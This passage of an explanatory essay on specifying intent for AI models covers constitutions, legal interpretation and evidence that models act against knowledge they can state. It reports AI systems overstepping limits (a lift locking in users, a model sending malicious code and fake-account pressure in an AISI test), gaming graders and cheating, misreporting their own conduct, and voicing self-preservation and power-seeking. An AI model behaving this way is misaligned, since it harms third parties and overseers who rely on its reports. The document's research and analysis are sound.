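A capable model can also interpret a seemingly clear rule in a surprising way. He et al. had GPT-4 control an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When a couple asked to go to the lobby during a virus lockdown, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later released them, reasoning that longer confinement would do more harm than good.

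To measure such differences, the researchers adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude, published by Anthropic in 2023. Five open models judged whether answers from real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, including a rule that answers should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was above 85%.

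Many of these conversations probably had little to do with the rule in question. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, a strict reader may fail an answer for expressing no concern for humanity, while a lenient one would pass it. He et al. point out that constitutional AI doesn't check whether a rule applies before using it. Adding that check might remove some of the disagreement without changing the rules.

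They tried two remedies borrowed from law. The first, *interpretive constraints*, leaves the rule unchanged and gives every judge a guide to reading it. Courts have developed such guides over centuries, such as keeping closely to the words or serving the rule's broader purpose. The researchers tested 12 of them on the five rules that caused the most disagreement among the models. Judges with no guide disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on every rule, but the best guide varied by rule. Most guides helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, while only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit. Someone would therefore have to choose and test a guide for each rule.

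The second remedy, *rule refinement*, changes the wording. One model applied each rule in 12 ways, using the 12 guides, and another rewrote the rule to bring the verdicts together. The researchers measured disagreement by *entropy*,

$$D = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the share of readings that give verdict $y$. With two possible verdicts, $D$ is 0 if all 12 readings agree, about 0.41 if one dissents and 1 if they split evenly.

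| What the original rule required | What the revised rule required | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, family and property | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
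| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The results come from 5,000 conversations that the rewriting did not use, so the improvement carried over to new cases. It also took little human work beyond having seven people check whether the meaning had changed. Most of them saw no substantial change in these five revisions.

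The first three revisions do require less, though. A soup recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so it clearly satisfies the new rule but only arguably the old one. Part of the agreement may come from turning a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something, which most answers satisfy by default. If the rule's author wanted models to speak up against cruelty, the revised rule no longer requires it. He et al. acknowledge that refining a rule doesn't guarantee a match with its author's intent. Less disagreement makes a rule more predictable, but the error rate falls only if the models agree on the right reading.

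Neither He and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues trained a model against the texts they tested, so their results concern how consistently models read a document. They do not show how far a model trained against a document could exploit it.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object to treating disagreement between models as noise. They argue that if models disagree about what benefits humanity, it is because reasonable people do too. A model that picks one reading has made a moral choice for which no identifiable person is accountable. It might be worse if every model agreed, because their shared reading would then look like the only correct one.

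How much this matters depends on whose intent the document expresses. When the robot's owner tells it to keep anything she might want, she can settle any dispute about whether that includes the newspaper, and a model that interprets her differently is mistaken. A chatbot with millions of users has no single person who can settle such disputes. Rewording a principle until the models interpret it the same way settles them without consulting most of the people affected.

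### Who should write and interpret the text

Because these documents are written in ordinary language, people who could never write a reward function can contribute to them. Anthropic credits Amanda Askell with most of the constitution's text and Joe Carlsmith with significant parts of it, and several Claude models also contributed. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec. Dozens of people have contributed text, and many more from the research, product, legal and policy teams review it. OpenAI says nobody can hold all the behaviours, the training process and their consequences in their head. Much of the drafting condenses work those teams have already done, so the hours spent on the document are only part of the total work.

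Members of the public can write principles too. He and colleagues describe an earlier project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, in which about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Some statements contradicted each other, and one required the AI to protect its own existence at all costs. The developers filtered the proposals and rewrote the successful ones to fit their training method. He and colleagues think many of the principles would be too vague to stand as laws, and that the process had no good way to tell bad faith from an unpopular but sincere view. OpenAI has also run pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, though it accepts that the studies don't yet reflect broad perspectives.

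The public is well placed to say what it wants, but turning that into text that works in unforeseen cases takes a separate skill. Nay argues that lawyers already have this skill, because making and interpreting law turns vague goals into usable directions. He would also take the values themselves from democratically made law, which he considers more legitimate than the beliefs of AI developers, though he admits that law partly reflects who has held power. However, law offers little guidance on many everyday matters, such as how someone likes her plates.

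These documents already use some legal techniques. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany notes that Anthropic defines its terms, gives examples, ranks its priorities and separates strong duties from weak ones. Anthropic also explains its reasoning, which partly answers He and colleagues' objection that constitutional AI keeps no record of why its authors chose a rule. Courts use such records to settle doubtful wording. Similarly, OpenAI wants its models to consult the Model Spec's opening statement of goals when a rule is ambiguous.

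Choosing examples also takes skill. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a LessWrong critique of an earlier version, objects that the spec's examples were mostly easy cases where several considerations pointed to the same answer. Such examples are quick to write but don't show a model where the boundary is. OpenAI now aims for hard prompts near an important boundary, and its writers must first agree on an answer to each one. OpenAI reports that real agreement is often possible once people write down the trade-off precisely.

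## What a trained language model already knows about intent

A principle such as "leave the table as its owner would expect to find it" can be short because the language model fills in the rest. The model has learned from a huge amount of human writing, including many descriptions of meals, hobbies and people annoyed to find something thrown away. So it can probably work out that a half-finished crossword is worth keeping, even if the robot's builders never thought about crosswords.

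Trained language models provide the strongest case that relocation can lower the burden. The information still comes from people, as in the conservation argument, but they wrote it down for other reasons and nobody has to supply it again. Developers only have to indicate which part of it they want. If a model can already distinguish a million ways of clearing a table, 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one, because $2^{20}$ is slightly over a million. Describing the same behaviour to a machine that has learned nothing about tables would take far more information.

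The saving covers only preferences that people share. Many people would keep the crossword, so a model can learn that from text. The owner still has to say that she wants her good plates laid flat, because that preference is particular to her.

Selecting the right part of this knowledge can also go wrong. Human writing describes liars and cheats as well as considerate guests, and a model can imitate any of them. The forum post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* calls misaligned "personas" of this sort the main problem with models' inner aims that developers have faced in practice. Its author is less worried that training on prediction alone would produce an agent instead of a predictor, and now puts that risk at 1–5%, down from 5–10%, because this hasn't happened even as models have grown much larger.

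### One general principle

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues tested how much a very short instruction could achieve. They were concerned that chatbots trained on human feedback sometimes expressed a wish for power or survival. When they asked one such model how it would protect something essential to its survival, it suggested secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force.

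The researchers first wrote four principles against each of five traits, 20 in all. The traits were stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication; a tendency to seek risk; and insistence on having an identity. They then replaced the 20 principles with a general one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They expressed it as nine differently worded questions, such as which response someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. They chose the wording somewhat arbitrarily and didn't try to improve it.

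Both versions trained a reward model through the comparison step of constitutional AI, with a model of 175 billion parameters as the judge. One comparison of the two versions used identical questions and answers, so only the principles could explain a difference in results. The researchers tested the reward models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, nearly all of which offered one harmless answer and one risky one.

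For some traits, the general principle worked nearly as well as the specific ones. It did worst on insistence on identity, where the reward model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has less to do with the good of humanity. The general reward model also judged ordinary harmful content better than one trained on human feedback. The researchers then used the general reward model to train a chatbot. Crowdworkers rated it almost as harmless as one trained with a more detailed constitution, and it expressed less desire for power.

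The general principle seemed to work against the nine traits only at 175 billion parameters, with a large jump from the next size down, 52 billion. We would expect this if the principle selects knowledge that smaller models lack. Today's models know far more, so this limit is mostly of historical interest.

Besides writing nine short questions about humanity, the researchers named five worrying traits and wrote 44 example questions, from which a model produced further traits and 97,706 training questions. Some of the specification was therefore in the choice of situations. The trait tests were also limited because they measured what models say about themselves, which may differ from what they do.

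Kundu and colleagues found that detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms. They also acknowledge that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that a model interprets "good for humanity" from its training data, so it may favour the perspectives most common there, and developers may find that bias hard to detect before release.

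Later papers, including *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), have used the one-line rule as a baseline for their own constitutions. *SciFi-Benchmark* calls the rule very effective. *C3AI* (2025) cuts 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15 before training a model on them. Anthropic, which ran the experiment, now uses a far longer constitution, so it evidently still thinks the detail is worth writing. That doesn't prove a short constitution would fail, because a long one has other benefits.

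### What Barnett and his critics disagree about

GPT-4's grasp of common sense led people to argue about whether AI had already solved a hard part of specification. Matthew Barnett (2023) addressed *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI.

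MIRI's earlier work often illustrated the danger with machines that take a wish literally. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

Barnett argues that GPT-4 shows *value identification* is easier than MIRI had suggested. He uses the term to mean producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. This requires more than an AI that understands human values, because such an AI might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 usually gives a sensible answer when people ask whether an outcome is good, and it generally does what they mean instead of what they literally say. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

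In the discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, which is a different and harder job than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would help a little but wouldn't address the main obstacle. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim Barnett had never made. Barnett's post states that MIRI always expected an advanced AI to understand human values.

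A reader then summarized the two sides in a way that Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. MIRI's side holds that human values are too complex for an AI to end up with them by chance. Barnett's side holds that a programmer can now point to those values, at least roughly, with one short line of code that asks GPT what is good. A critic objected that a line of code could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and that nobody thinks this would solve the problem. Another reader replied that a stranger on the phone would be slow and wouldn't know the situation, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

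Both sides therefore accept that an advanced AI would understand human values, and that understanding them doesn't guarantee acting on them. They disagree about how much of the original difficulty was obtaining a usable source of human-like judgements. In Barnett's admittedly rough caricature of MIRI's view, choosing the right values is 1% of the problem and getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal is the other 99%. By Brooks's formula, removing that 1% would make the job about 1% faster. If value identification was half the work, removing it would make the job twice as fast.

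MIRI's defenders also gave a reason to expect the remaining part to stay hard. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions, so "reality 'bites back'", but an AI with the wrong preferences can predict just as well as one with the right ones. A critic pointed out that developers choose the feedback, so training can penalise bad behaviour as firmly as false beliefs. A defender replied that this may not be enough, because an AI that wants something else would behave well throughout training if it believed that pleasing its developers would help it get what it wants, and training would then not select against it.

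The two sides also disagree about whether a trained model has the right knowledge. One sceptic replied that a safe superintelligence needs values such as *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction, which aren't part of ordinary human life and so aren't in the training text. Another reader answered that people do write about these ideas, and that a model's grasp of them could give at least a first approximation.

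Barnett's standard, the judgement of an average person, may also be too low for some uses. That judgement is a good guide to whether a robot has cleared a table properly. But the experiments on reward models and rubrics showed that a judge can be right about ordinary behaviour and still reward bad behaviour once a system optimises against it. A language model that answers moral questions sensibly could have the same weakness when used as a source of reward.

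A year later, Barnett restated his point. He wrote that around 2015 many people who worried about AI expected a general system to pursue a flawed goal rigidly and literally, but that current language models usually carry out instructions as their users intend. This claim is about behaviour, so behavioural tests can support or undermine it.

### Recognising harm and causing it anyway

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes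 the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations to examine whether the model acted as it did because it didn't know it was dealing with real people. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI argues that such failures matter beyond testing because people increasingly let models carry out long tasks without supervision.

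So the model often had the relevant knowledge and could state it, but did not act on it during the task. Anthropic found something similar when it investigated several earlier incidents in which its models broke into real systems. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. A clearer principle against harming people would probably not have helped much, because the models already had reasons, however bad, for thinking it didn't apply.

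For its test, AISI deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models, so the 21% is no guide to ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between stated judgement and behaviour in models from other companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. METR likewise found that OpenAI's o3 could understand a user's intent and still cheat.

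In a separate set of hacking tests, AISI counted how often models cheated, which it defines as going outside the scope of the task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. All five models cheated without being prompted to. AISI used an automated monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions, and it may have missed some cases. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

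But the models' stated judgements weren't always sound either. When AISI asked them afterwards whether they had cheated, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. They may have failed to apply the rules to their own case or learned to defend what they had done. Either way, a developer can't rely on a model's account of its own conduct to find the faults.

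### When the grader wants something else

The same knowledge that helps a model work out what its developers want also helps it work out what its grader will reward. For most of training these are the same, so a model trying to do what its developers want behaves identically to one trying to satisfy the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

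Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both were then given a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

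| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Each copy had learned both what the leadership wanted and what the grader rewarded. The late version mostly did what it believed the grader would reward, sometimes after acknowledging the conflict in its reasoning. Further reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader but no more responsive to its developers' wishes.

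The pattern also appeared where nothing moral was at stake. Højmark and colleagues instilled beliefs about programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. Preferences between two parties changed little when neither was the grader. The strength of the trend toward the grader varied from test to test.

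The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because the versions tested had no safety training. They also come almost entirely from coding, where models get a lot of reinforcement learning and it is often obvious what a grader will check. The researchers carefully balanced the documents about each party, but they can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured the grader.

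In an evaluation cited by Højmark and colleagues, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, then close to release, also targeted its grader. The model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

When the late version of o3 believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, less often than the early version did. On a more hopeful reading, a model that seeks a grader's approval will behave well wherever it expects the grader to look, provided the grader rewards exactly what developers want. But that puts the specification burden back on the grader, and reward models and rubrics have gaps. It is also unclear what the model will do when it believes nobody is grading.

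"Do what the developers intend" and "do what the grader rewards" are equally short goals for a model that already understands both. One reply to Barnett's post argued that the relevant measure is a goal's simplicity relative to what the model already knows. By that standard, the right goal is easier to specify to a better-informed model, but not necessarily easier to reach than the wrong one. The 20 yes-or-no answers that pick out a way of clearing the table are enough only if training responds to those answers and not to something that usually accompanies them.

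### Checking behaviour instead of knowledge

Developers can therefore leave much of the specification for widely shared wishes unwritten, but they still have to make the model act on its stored knowledge and check that it does. Højmark and colleagues explain why the usual remedy for a faulty proxy, adding training examples in which the proxy and the intent differ, may not work here. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will score well on those examples too, so training might teach it more about graders without changing what it pursues.

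Checking is also harder than it looks, because it is much easier to test what a model knows than what it does. Asking a robot's model whether it should throw away a half-finished crossword takes seconds. In an invented case, the model answers correctly 99% of the time but leaves the crossword alone only 90% of the time when it actually clears the table. An engineer who relied on the questions would expect the robot to throw away 10 crosswords in 1,000 meals, but it would throw away 100.

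Testing behaviour directly takes many trials. If a robot fails each independent trial with probability $p$, the chance that it completes $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the engineer needs about 300 trials without a failure, because $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. For a rate below 0.1%, she needs about 3,000. These figures cover only one kind of failure, and they assume the robot behaves the same way in a trial as in a home.

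The AISI incident casts doubt on that assumption. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model that invents reasons for its actions is harder to monitor, and that such reasons make bad behaviour harder to study in simulations. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning includes a claim that the situation isn't real. An evaluator who follows this advice has more cases to investigate, and someone has to read the model's reasoning closely enough to judge whether its stated reason was valid.

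Developers and evaluators do this work instead of the robot's owner, and the same trials can serve many users. Three thousand trials would be far too many for one household, but for a robot in 10,000 homes they come to less than a third of a trial per home. The developer may have to repeat them for each new version of the model, since o3 changed so much between its early and late versions with more of the same training.
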